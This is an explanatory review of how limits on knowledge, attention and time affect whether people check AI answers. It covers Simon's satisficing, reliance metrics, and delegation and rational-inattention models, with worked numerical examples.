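# Bounded Rationality and Reliance on AI: How Limited Knowledge, Attention and Time Affect Whether People Check AI Outputs

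## What appropriate reliance means when time, attention and knowledge are limited

Bounded rationality is the view that people choose sensibly within limits on their knowledge, time and ability to process information. The social scientist Herbert Simon developed this view in the 1950s. These limits affect anyone who receives an answer from an AI system, because checking whether the answer is correct (verification) takes knowledge, effort and time. Researchers in psychology, economics, medicine and human-computer interaction have studied when people check AI answers and when they accept them unchecked. Judging their findings requires some idea of what people with these limits should have done.

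Suppose a caller to a tenants' advice line has two minutes left of a lunch break and wants to know how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The caseworker knows that the law sets a notice period and remembers that it changed recently, but not to what. A chatbot gives a plausible answer of sixty days' written notice and names a statute. Finding the right clause in the statute would take perhaps five minutes. The caseworker can pass the answer on, go with a shaky memory of thirty days, use the two minutes to check that the statute exists and concerns rent, or offer to call back. Whether passing the answer on is sensible depends on how often the chatbot is right about such things, how good the caseworker's memory is and how much a mistake would harm the caller, none of which the caseworker knows precisely.

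### Simon on limited knowledge and computation

Economic theory in Simon's day assumed that a chooser knows the options, can rank every outcome and can compute which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence of people performing such computations in complex choices. He proposed a much simpler procedure. The chooser uses an aspiration level to separate satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, examines options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one.

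Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but may never have both offers to choose between. The acceptable price, or aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not, which keeps a seller in a bad market from holding out forever. In a 1956 sequel, Simon focused on the chooser's surroundings and used the word "satisfice" for this way of choosing. Nigel Franks, writing about behavioural ecology, describes that paper as centred on a model of a hypothetical organism foraging for the food it needs to survive.

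In the appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon shows that the seller could, in principle, set the acceptance price optimally. Each day's price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and setting the best possible acceptance prices afterwards. But calculating this requires nearly complete information about the offers likely to arrive on every later day. A seller without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. Deciding how long to search can therefore require more knowledge than searching does. The caseworker has the same problem, because the value of a check depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and the caseworker can find that out only by checking. Formal models in which people weigh the attention a decision takes against its benefits usually assume they have this kind of knowledge, whereas Simon's central argument was that people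 generally lack it.

The analogy between the house and the chatbot is limited because a seller can see what an offer is worth, but a reader can't see whether an AI answer is correct. The reader can see only that the answer is fluent, perhaps that it has a citation, and how well it fits what they already believe. A person who stops at the first good-enough answer may therefore be stopping at the first answer that looks good enough. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, draws a related inference from Simon: AI can loosen some limits, such as the effort needed to produce an analysis, while evidence remains as hard to evaluate as before, so checking becomes relatively more important. Hill presents this as a theoretical extension of Simon's work.

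### Choosing under a deadline

Simon's 1955 paper is mostly about knowledge and computation. Later summaries, including the encyclopedia entry *Bounded rationality*, list available time as a separate limit. Time is the easiest of the three to vary in a laboratory.

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, a report that became a journal article in 1988, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) started with a computer simulation. They broke ten decision rules into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two, and measured effort by counting the steps. The most thorough rule weighs every attribute of every option and adds up the results. Without a limit, its accuracy is 1.0 by definition, on a scale where random choice scores 0. Under a cap of fifty steps, it dropped to about 0.2 in one of the four simulated settings. A cruder rule, elimination by aspects, discards every option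 that falls below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute. Its accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and in three of the four settings it beat all the other rules under the tightest cap, because a quick look at every option worked better than a careful look at a few.

Sixteen Duke University undergraduates then chose among gambles, four at a time, for a chance to win up to $9.99. A program called Mouselab hid each payoff and probability behind a box. Students had to move the cursor into a box to read the number, so the program could log what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. On half the problems, they had only 15 seconds. The students opened boxes 16.7 times on average under the deadline and 35.0 times without it. Under the deadline, they also spent less time on each box (0.49 seconds against 0.67) and gave a slightly larger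 share of their time to the most likely outcome (40% against 37%). They moved somewhat toward comparing the gambles one attribute at a time, the pattern that had held up well in the simulation. Ten other students with a milder limit of 25 seconds still sped up, but the narrowing of attention was marginal and they showed no change of method.

Payne and colleagues suggested that people under time pressure first work faster, then filter what they look at, and change strategy only when that is not enough. This order is a hypothesis based on comparing two small groups, and they did not observe the same person going through the stages. The speeding up is well supported, but the evidence for a change in strategy is mixed. Even in the 15-second group, the main index of strategy fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, though a second index passed it.

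The deadline made the students' choices less accurate in the first twenty problems, but by the second twenty they chose about as well with it as without it. This is encouraging about hurried people, although the students had everything they needed on one screen and every number behind the boxes was true. An AI answer may be false, and the evidence against it is usually somewhere else. Accepting it is also a simpler strategy than any of the ten in the simulation except random choice.

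Trying harder does not always help. In the experiments in *When time is money*, where delay carried a cost, participants had a lower expected payoff when they aimed for accuracy than when they aimed to save effort.

### Appropriate reliance, overreliance and underreliance

Reliance refers to whether people follow AI advice or override it, while trust is their attitude toward the system. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, and they list time constraints among the other influences. For example, a caseworker may doubt a chatbot's answer but pass it on anyway because the caller is about to hang up.

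Appropriate reliance means telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Suppose a user asks an AI system 100 yes-or-no questions, the system answers 80 correctly, and the user responds to its answers as follows.

| | AI right (80) | AI wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 78 | 15 |
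| User overrides | 2 | 5 |

With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one produces the right one, so the final score is 78 + 5 = 83. The user rejects 2 of the 80 correct answers (2.5% underreliance) and accepts 15 of the 20 wrong ones (75% overreliance). Someone who accepted 93 answers at random would on average keep 74.4 correct ones and override 1.4 wrong ones, for a score of 75.8. This user can evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, and scores three points higher than the AI system alone despite accepting most of its errors.

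A second user might accept 65 of the right answers and only 2 of the wrong ones, which again gives a score of 65 + 18 = 83. The first user hardly ever overrides the AI and the second does so a third of the time, yet their accuracy is the same. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, two explanations or other aids can look equally effective in a study even though one made people override more often and the other less.

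Researchers also disagree about how many of the fifteen accepted errors to count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main conventions, each used in ten of them. Under the traditional one, every accepted error counts. Under the newer one, an error counts only if the person had the correct answer before seeing the advice and then switched to a wrong one, which medical researchers call a negative consultation. If our user would have got nine of the fifteen wrong anyway, the advice caused six errors. When people are hurried and half-informed, mistakes they would have made without any AI may well be the majority of those counted under the traditional convention.

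### Measuring reliance and measuring checking

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Agreement overstates the AI's influence, because a caseworker who already knew that the notice period was sixty days agrees with the chatbot without having relied on it. Switching avoids this problem by measuring how often people adopted the advice when their first answer differed from it. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of their 22 experiments, and object that neither reflects whether the advice was correct.

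For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the caseworker guesses that a repair will cost $400, the AI system estimates $600, and the caseworker settles on $550. The weight is (550 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.75, which means the caseworker moved three quarters of the way to the advice. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It also ignores the actual cost. If the repair costs $420, moving toward the advice increased the caseworker's error from $20 to $130, but the weight is still 0.75.

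Measuring switching or the weight of advice requires an answer from people before they see the recommendation, and 20 of the 22 experiments included designs that collected this first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions the recommendation is on the screen from the start, and that writing down a first guess may anchor people to it.

A more basic limitation is that all of these measures compare one answer with another, and none records whether anybody checked. The caseworker who arrived at $550 may have phoned two builders, or may have moved most of the way without checking anything. Moving without a check can also be reasonable. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their average has half the error variance of either one, so a weight of 0.5 can be the best response for someone who has verified nothing. A person who looks an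 answer up, finds it correct and follows it is counted as accepting it, while another may reject a correct answer out of dislike for chatbots, without looking at the evidence. An acceptance rate therefore cannot separate following advice from failing to check it.

To observe checking, a researcher has to record what people do between seeing an answer and acting on it, including which sources they open, what they search for and how long they spend on the evidence. Mouselab did this for gambles in the 1980s. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes, clicks and screens of 40 freelance developers who were building web applications with AI help. They then had a language model estimate how an average person would have done each assisted step alone. The score is the share of steps saved, (m − n)/m, where n is the number of steps observed and m is the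 estimated number without AI. For example, taking ten steps instead of sixteen gives a score of 0.375. The score distinguished developers with a one-hour limit from those with four hours, while the share of AI-written code in the finished program did not do so reliably.

That score covers planning and writing as well as checking, so a high value does not prove that anyone skipped a check. Padmakumar and colleagues label steps in which the developer questioned, debugged or pushed back on the output, and this label is more relevant to checking.

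Records of this kind can miss checks that happened and suggest checks that didn't, because an expert may compare an answer with memory without clicking anything, and a person may open a tab without reading it. The content of the page also matters. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations of AI advice help mainly when they let the person verify it. The best evidence combines a record of the search with whether the advice and the final answer were correct, but few experiments have all three.

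### What this person could have achieved in the time

A fair standard judges reliance by what this person, with this knowledge, could have achieved in the time available. The caseworker who passes on "sixty days" has plainly done too little compared with a tenancy lawyer who has a free afternoon, but Simon would have called that a different question. He would have separated how a person should act given certain limits from how to extend the person's abilities so that the action would look better "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model." The fair standard for reliance addresses the first question.

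Suppose the user has time to check only ten of the AI system's 100 answers and must accept the other 90 as they are. Suppose also that checking always yields the correct answer. Accepting all 100 answers without checking scores 80. Checking ten at random catches two errors on average and raises the score to 82. If all ten checked answers are errors, the score rises to 90, the highest possible under these limits. A user who scores 83 has therefore gained three of the ten points that checking could add. Comparing that score with 100 would count 17 points as missed, including ten that the user could not have gained. If the user would have scored 60 working alone in the same time, relying heavily on the AI system was right, even though some errors got through.

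What counts as success also depends on the purpose. Padmakumar and colleagues found that developers who handed more work to the tool generally understood their own code less well, but a few who handed over a fairly large amount still understood it well, apparently because they were using the tool to learn. Weaker understanding may be acceptable when someone only needs a working program by the end of the day, but it is a problem for whoever has to maintain the program next year.

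This standard can excuse a person for not checking an answer without excusing the two-minute deadline. One can object that it is too forgiving, since a short enough deadline would excuse almost any unchecked answer, but an advice line that gives its staff no time to open a statute may still be badly run even if every caseworker behaves sensibly. To apply the standard in an experiment, researchers have to include people who work without AI under the same deadline, or at least record first answers given under it. Otherwise they can't tell whether greater reliance in the hurried group was a failure or an improvement on what those people would have done alone.

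The range of permitted responses also matters. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one option would bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the given options and tried to invent safer ones. The caseworker's offer to call back is an option of that sort. Many experiments on AI advice only let participants accept or reject the advice within a time limit, so they cannot make a phone call before deciding, as a careful person might.

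## Theories and models of when people check

Theories of checking predict what someone like the caseworker will do with two spare minutes and an unconfirmed answer. Theories from psychology describe how people's attention to a system declines once they have found it reliable. Theories from economics and computer science treat checking as a trade-off, in which people spend time and effort to improve their chance of being right and stop when more checking no longer seems worth the effort. Nearly all of these theories predict less checking when knowledge, mental capacity or time is short. They differ on whether less checking makes decisions worse, and on whether AI help makes a person under pressure look more or less carefully.

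### From automation complacency to AI complacency

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists who studied people supervising automated systems described two problems. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right, and automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. Researchers typically treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, so it depends partly on workload and not just on how much someone trusts the machine.

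Supervising a system for a whole shift is different from reading one answer and deciding what to do with it. Nosrati and Motaghi (2025), in *The AI Complacency Model*, carry the older idea over to generative AI and combine it with bounded rationality. Their model is a chain. When users perceive an AI system as reliable, they shift from systematic to heuristic processing of what it tells them. This shift lowers their vigilance, and lower vigilance makes them perform worse. For the caseworker, systematic processing would mean comparing the sixty days with the wording of the statute. Heuristic processing would mean noticing that the answer is fluent, names a statute and comes from a tool that was fine yesterday. The distinction comes from dual-process theories, which separate quick, effortless thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. (Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory adds AI as a third kind.)

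Three aspects of bounded rationality act as moderators: limited knowledge, limited processing capacity and limited time. They change how strongly perceived reliability affects processing. If two caseworkers think equally well of the chatbot, the one with a caller waiting will presumably rely more on heuristic processing.

Nosrati and Motaghi propose the model without data. They also propose a Vigilance-Reliability Matrix for identifying patterns of interaction. A verbal model like this can predict the direction of an effect but not its size, so it can't be used to estimate how much time pressure would make a caseworker stop opening statutes.

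The last step in the chain, from lower vigilance to worse performance, is the most doubtful. If a chatbot is right 99 times out of 100 and its user has other work to do, checking less may do almost no harm and free the user for something more useful. Whether it does depends on what errors a check would have caught and how much time and effort it would have taken, and a verbal model doesn't include those quantities.

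### A worker who can delegate and check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses the probability d of handing a task to an AI system and the effort s to spend checking the output, both between 0 and 1. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. The detection function φ(s) is the probability that effort s catches an error if there is one. This probability is zero when the worker makes no effort, and each further bit of effort adds less to it than the bit before. Workers with greater checking skill, α, catch more errors with the same effort.

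A task can come out right in three ways. The worker does it by hand and succeeds, or the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and then succeeds by hand. If p_w is the worker's success rate by hand and p_a is the AI's, then

success = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

The worker's payoff rises with success and falls with failure, manual work (C_w), checking (C_v(s)) and redoing the task after catching an error. For any given level of checking, the payoff is a straight line in d, so the worker does best by either never delegating (d = 0) or always delegating (d = 1). This leaves three regimes: manual work, unchecked delegation and checked delegation. A small difference in ability can move a worker abruptly from one regime to another. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of d, some workers delegated only part of the time and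 the switch became smoother, but the three regimes remained.

The three limits of bounded rationality have fairly natural counterparts here. Knowledge corresponds to α, because someone who knows tenancy law will spot a wrong notice period sooner. Processing capacity corresponds to the cost of checking, since the same check takes more out of a tired or distracted person. Time corresponds to a budget, τ_c, that rules out any plan that does not fit within it:

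(1 − d)·C_w + d·C_v(s) ≤ τ_c

This assignment is partly a convenience, because Huang and colleagues let τ_c stand for either time or mental resources.

In the model's main example, an AI system is right 65% of the time and a worker doing the task by hand is right 75% of the time. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Running the AI doesn't reduce the worker's payoff, but checking with effort s reduces it by s, and φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). Manual work reduces the payoff by 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency, so the reduction is 2.5 for a worker with β = 0.5.

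For this worker, catching an error is worth 8. A successful redo turns a loss of 6 into a gain of 8, a difference of 14, and it works 75% of the time, which comes to 10.5. Subtracting the 2.5 for the manual work leaves 8. Since the AI is wrong in 35% of cases, the net benefit of checking is

0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s = 2.8·φ(s) − s

The first bit of effort raises φ at a rate of 2α, which yields a benefit of 5.6α per unit of cost. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. A worker with a lower α can reason correctly and still accept everything the AI produces, including the 35% that is wrong.

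At α = 0.5, the best effort level is 0.67. The worker then catches 40% of the AI's errors and succeeds 75.6% of the time, slightly more often than with manual work. The table compares this worker's options and shows the payoff to an employer, who in this illustration gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the worker's effort cost.

| | Tasks right | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
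|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 75.0% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Unchecked delegation | 65.0% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checked delegation, effort 0.67 | 75.6% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Checked delegation, effort 0.2 | 69.4% | 3.4 | 5.9 |

The last row shows the result with a time budget of 0.2. This is too short for the 0.67 of checking, so the worker spends all of it on a shorter check that catches about 17% of the errors. Success falls from 75.6% to 69.4%, below the 75% of manual work. But manual work takes 2.5, which exceeds the budget, so 69.4% is the best the worker could have achieved in the time available.

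The budget is more generous than a real deadline because it leaves out redoing the task when a check finds an error. Redoing it takes 2.5, more than twelve times the budget. A worker who has no more time can't fix an error after catching it, so success stays at 65%. The worker can at most hold the answer back, as the caseworker does by offering to call again. The model also leaves out hurried manual work, since the worker either does the whole job at 75% accuracy or hands it over. The model therefore can't be used to compare the AI with a rushed guess, and the caseworker with a vague memory of thirty days needs that comparison.

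Huang and colleagues also applied a budget of 0.6 to workers of every ability. Some who had been working by hand switched to delegating without checking, because manual work now exceeded the budget and they were too bad at checking for it to be worth the effort. This increased the number of workers whose employers would have been better off without AI.

Workers have less reason to check a more accurate AI system. If accuracy rises from 65% to 95%, the net benefit of checking for the worker with β = 0.5 becomes 0.05 × 8 × φ(s) − s, and checking is worthwhile only if α exceeds 1.25. The illustration only covers α from 0 to 1, so none of these workers would check anything. They would still be right 95% of the time, far more often than anyone in the table. In this case, vigilance disappears and performance improves, contrary to the last link in Nosrati and Motaghi's chain.

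The same calculation applied to the employer's payoff shows that the employer benefits from having anyone with α above 0.16 check a 95% accurate system, because the employer loses more from a failure and bears only part of the effort. When α is between 0.16 and 1.25, checking is therefore worthwhile for the employer but not for the worker. Telling such a worker to be more careful is unlikely to do much, since the decision not to check doesn't come from inattention.

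Getting better at checking can make results worse. For example, a more efficient worker, with β = 0.75 and a burden of only 1.25 for manual work, does the task by hand at α = 0.25 and succeeds 75% of the time. At α = 0.26, delegating and checking with an effort of 0.57 becomes slightly more attractive, and success drops to 71%. The worker is slightly better off because of the saved effort, but the employer is worse off. Huang and colleagues find a region of such cases, in which people are good enough at checking to start delegating but not good enough to make up for the AI's errors. This region shrinks when the employer observes and rewards checking.

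### Attention as a cost

The worker in that model knows in advance what each unit of checking will catch. In models of rational inattention, which began with the economist Christopher Sims, people don't know what they will find, and they choose how much information to take in, given that attention takes effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, used such a model to study what happens when a machine supplies some of the information without any effort on the person's part.

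In the model, a person decides whether something is good or bad, as when the caseworker sorts landlords' notices into valid and invalid. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Before looking at a notice, the caseworker believes it is valid with probability μ. Looking reduces the uncertainty, which the model measures by entropy, and each unit of uncertainty removed subtracts λ from the payoff. Time pressure or a second task raises λ.

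The proofs that Boyacı and colleagues published with the paper give the probability that a person who uses attention optimally will decide "valid":

p = μ/(1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − μ)/(e^(1/λ) − 1)

Writing E for e^(1/λ), this simplifies to

p = (μ(E + 1) − 1)/(E − 1)

When p reaches 1, the caseworker is going to decide "valid" whatever the notice contains, so there is no point in reading it. Setting p = 1 and solving for μ gives the belief above which a person stops looking:

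μ = E/(1 + E) = e^(1/λ)/(1 + e^(1/λ))

This limit is 88% at λ = 0.5 and 73% at λ = 1. The caseworker decides "invalid" without reading below a matching lower limit, which is 12% at λ = 0.5 and 27% at λ = 1.

The formula applies to a chatbot's yes-or-no answers if μ is the chance that an answer is right. A system that gets 80 of 100 questions right falls between the two upper cut-offs, so someone with an attention cost of λ = 0.5 will look into its answers, while the same person on a busier day, at λ = 1, will accept them all without looking.

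The cut-off is also the accuracy that people reach when they check. With λ = 0.5, people who start out between 12% and 88% sure keep checking until they are 88% sure. The cut-off works much like Simon's aspiration level, except that it follows from λ, whereas Simon's seller had to find the level by trial and error.

The model then adds a machine, which in the main version provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information at no attention cost. Suppose that 20% of notices are valid and that software checks their dates without error. 60% of the notices fail this check and are therefore certainly invalid. Half of those that pass are valid, but the caseworker has to read them to find out which. The effort in the table is the total attention cost per notice.

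| Attention cost λ | Effort without software | Effort with software | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.066 | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.044 | 80% | 89% |

At λ = 1, the caseworker without software rejects every notice unread and is right 80% of the time. The software leaves a smaller pile in which rejecting every notice would be right only half the time. Those notices are worth reading even when attention is scarce, so the caseworker puts in more effort with the software than without it. At λ = 0.5, the caseworker was already reading notices, and the software slightly reduces that work. The effect changes direction at a λ of about 0.51 in this example. More generally, Boyacı and colleagues found that machine input increases effort when people are most constrained, whereas one would expect the opposite if hurried people used AI to avoid thinking.

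Their result applies only when comparing people with and without the software under the same pressure. In the table, effort among people with the software falls from 0.066 to 0.044 as the pressure on their attention rises, so a busier caseworker still checks less. Both effects hold in the same model, but an experiment that varied only the deadline would not detect the effect of having the software.

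The software also changes the mix of errors. At λ = 1, the caseworker without software rejects every notice, so they never accept an invalid one but wrongly reject all the valid ones, which are 20% of the total. With the software, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections each make up about 5% of cases. Overall accuracy is better, but someone who monitored only wrong acceptances would conclude that the software had made the caseworker careless.

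In this model the machine never reduces overall accuracy, even in an extension where its results are less conclusive and shift the person's beliefs less. But Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, showed that this kind of result depends on there being only two possible states, such as valid and invalid. They proved that with two states AI advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision, whatever the available actions and payoffs, and for a broad class of attention costs, but it can when there are three states.

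In their example, a doctor must decide whom to treat. Treatment is worth 1 for low-risk patients (30% of the total), 3 for severe cases (10%) and −3 for the remaining 60%, whom it harms. The attention cost is 1. Working alone, the doctor looks into the cases and treats about 86% of the severe ones, 44% of the low-risk ones and 1% of those whom treatment would harm. The average benefit is 0.36 per patient.

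Even simple advice can do harm here. Suppose an AI system flags every severe case and is never wrong. The doctor treats everyone it flags. Only a third of the other patients would benefit from treatment, and only slightly, so finding out which ones is no longer worth the doctor's attention. The doctor treats none of them, and the average benefit falls to 0.30. Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown, meaning that advice resolves enough uncertainty to stop an inquiry that would have been useful. The doctor is better off because all the attention that went into looking is free for other things, but the patients as a group are worse off, even though the advice was correct in every case.

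Many questions that people put to AI systems have more than two possible states. For example, an answer about a notice period can be right, give the wrong number of days, or be correct for a different kind of tenancy. The guarantee for two states is therefore a weak basis for expecting free and accurate advice always to improve decisions. It is an even weaker basis for trusting that inaccurate advice will help, because the people in both models know exactly how informative the machine is and so cannot be misled by a confident wrong answer that seems to come from a better system.

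### Learning how often the AI is wrong

Outside such models, people seldom know how often the AI is wrong. Huang and colleagues briefly considered a worker who misjudges this. If the worker with β = 0.5 believes that the AI is right 70% of the time but the true figure is 65%, the skill needed to make checking worthwhile rises from 0.18 to 0.21, and a few more workers stop checking. The model doesn't explain where the wrong belief came from or whether experience would correct it.

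*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) includes learning in its simulation of 400 agents facing a series of 100 tasks. For each task, an agent solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer or verifies that answer, and then updates its belief about the AI. An agent that verifies learns whether the answer was correct, partly correct or wrong, while one that accepts without checking gets a weaker signal that also makes the AI look better than it is. An unfounded good opinion of the AI can therefore last, because agents that hold it seldom do the checking that would correct it.

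Biswas measures overreliance by scoring each unchecked answer 1 if it is wrong and 0.5 if it is partly correct, then averaging over all tasks. On hard tasks, overreliance was 0.28 with a poor AI system and 0.12 with a good one. Regret, which is how much worse an agent did than it would have done with the best choice each time, was higher with the good system (0.44) than with the poor one (0.17). With the poor system, the agents accepted many errors, but they would also have done badly on their own. The good system led them to defer almost always, even when they would have done better alone. The agents with the good system therefore had more to gain from better decisions, despite their lower overreliance.

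By this measure, even an agent that follows the best policy shows some overreliance. If an AI system is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and the best policy is to accept its answers, then an agent that always accepts them has an overreliance of 0.15 and zero regret.

The agents could also watch each other. When they only shared their experiences of the AI, their opinions converged but average overreliance barely changed. Overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when Biswas made unchecked use more attractive to agents who saw their neighbours doing it. Biswas assumed both this attraction and the overly favourable signal from unchecked answers. The simulation shows what would happen in an office where people behaved this way, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

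Suppliers of advice may also respond to how much people check. In *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026), a recommender decides how many false recommendations to include, knowing that checking is more burdensome for some people than for others. Including more false recommendations reduces the share of people who accept a recommendation unchecked, much as raising a price reduces the quantity sold. Most of the other models treat the AI's error rate as given, but if AI suppliers behave like this recommender, the error rate depends partly on how much their users check.

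### Predictions that separate the accounts

The three main models (complacency, delegation and rational inattention) all predict that people will check AI advice less as a deadline gets tighter, so even repeated findings of this effect can't show which model is right.

An experiment that gave half of its participants AI advice and imposed a deadline on half of each group would be more informative. The rational inattention model predicts that under the deadline, people with advice may investigate more than people without it, at least where those without it would have guessed. Nosrati and Motaghi's chain gives no reason to expect this. The delegation model cannot really make this comparison, since people check only what they have delegated and those without AI have nothing to check. The researchers would need to record how much participants investigate the question itself, not only how much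 they check the AI's answer.

Varying the stakes is another way to test these models. If success and failure mattered twice as much to the worker with β = 0.5, the minimum skill at which checking is worthwhile would fall from 0.18 to 0.08, so more people should check and those who already did should check harder. Rational inattention implies much the same, because attention depends on how much effort it takes relative to the value of being right. The complacency model does not include stakes among its three moderators. If people kept accepting answers unchecked when a lot depended on them and they had the time and knowledge to check, that would favour complacency over calculation as the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues have tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

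The accounts also differ on the role of reputation. In the complacency model, people start checking less because the AI seems reliable, whereas in the basic delegation model they respond to its actual reliability. In both models, telling people that a system is excellent should reduce their checking if they have nothing else to go on. After a few dozen tasks with feedback, though, a rational user should ignore the description and rely on the system's record. A rational model would have trouble explaining why the description still affected checking at that point.

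Finally, the delegation model predicts jumps in behavior. A very efficient worker, with β = 0.9, does everything by hand until α reaches about 0.59, then delegates everything and checks with an effort of 0.87. A gradual change in a group average would be consistent with this, because people may switch at different points. Testing the prediction would therefore require following individuals as they get better at checking.

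The disagreement that matters most in practice is over whether checking less does harm. Nosrati and Motaghi expect reduced vigilance to impair performance. In the delegation model, the effect depends on whether the AI or the person is more accurate and on whose payoff is counted. In the rational inattention model with two states, free information from the machine improves decisions whether people then look more or less. Researchers cannot settle this disagreement by recording only how often people check.

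### Whether a rational model can be wrong

The mathematical models belong to a broader approach that treats the mind as making the best use of limited resources. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes this approach and borrows a standard from AI research called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Applied to people, the standard requires only what a mind with limited time and computing power can achieve, so it is always possible to meet. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and suggests that users may accept an output without verifying it when a task demands more mental resources than they have available.

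Almost any behaviour can look optimal under some assumption about how much time and effort it takes. If a person checks, a researcher can infer that checking took little effort, and if not, that it took a lot. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the general difficulty that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, and they propose using optimality to narrow the possibilities. However, assuming optimality rules out few of them when the researcher is free to set the time and effort required after seeing the behaviour.

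An observer sees the worker with α = 0.5 check with an effort of 0.2, when the best effort in the model is 0.67. A time budget of 0.2 would explain this, but so would fatigue that raised the burden of each unit of checking from 1 to 1.94, stakes of 8.8 instead of 14, or a mistaken belief that the AI is right 82% of the time. All four produce the same effort and the same 69.4% success rate, so the observer cannot tell from these results which one is responsible. The difference matters because each calls for a different remedy. More time, for example, will not help a worker who overestimates the AI's accuracy.

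Huang and colleagues also had to assume that checking was rational when they fitted their model to a clinician who had diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician was fully correct in 44.7% of 38 cases alone and 39.5% with AI, and took about a third less time per case with it. The AI by itself was fully correct in 36.8%. Time served as the measure of effort. Nobody had measured what a correct diagnosis was worth to the clinician, so Huang and colleagues inferred it by assuming that the observed amount of checking was optimal. With that value, the model implied that the clinician would be better off not using the AI at all. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to estimate parameters from data, and it couldn't have tested whether the clinician checked rationally because the estimate depended on assuming that the clinician did.

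Testing a rational model requires measuring its costs separately. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) made some progress on this outside AI by comparing formulas for the mental cost of using a more complex strategy. A quadratic formula, in which the cost rises at an increasing rate, fitted people's choices best. In the delegation example, a worker with α = 0.1 never checks if the cost is linear, but checks with an effort of 0.25 if the cost is s², because the first bit of checking then adds almost no cost. If the mental costs of checking AI answers are also quadratic, which nobody has shown, then a complete failure to check is harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort than the linear example implies.

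An experimenter can also avoid the measurement problem by setting the costs of checking. For example, participants could press a button and wait thirty seconds to see the evidence. They would know the payment for each right answer and the charge for each second, and they would have had time to learn the AI system's error rate. The experimenter could then use the model to predict which participants should press the button, and the model would be wrong if they didn't.

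## Deadlines and the choice to accept a recommendation

Laboratory studies of time pressure usually set a deadline and let participants decide how much to check. In a typical experiment, a person looks at an image or a puzzle, gets a recommendation from an automated aid, and has between two seconds and a minute to accept or reject it. A short deadline can increase acceptance by leaving no time to inspect the evidence. It can also make people's own judgment so much worse that following the aid becomes the better choice. Some deadlines cut people off before they answer, and the experimenter then has to decide how to count the missing answer. Acceptance rates alone can't separate these effects, so interpreting them requires the details of each task.

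### Target detection and luggage screening

The earliest experiments used simple automated aids, and their results seem to conflict. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those with time to evaluate its recommendations. This greater dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable.

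Time pressure could improve people's performance by making them less likely to overrule a good aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which unhurried people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Hurried people followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when they were easy to find.

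Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found that a shorter time limit did not increase dependence on an aid. Their 45 novice participants searched X-ray images of bags for a gun or a knife. One group had five seconds per image and the other ten. For half of the images, an aid with 85% accuracy indicated whether the bag contained a weapon, but not where. Participants' accuracy was 90.4% with the longer limit and 83.7% with the shorter one, and the aid did not significantly change this difference.

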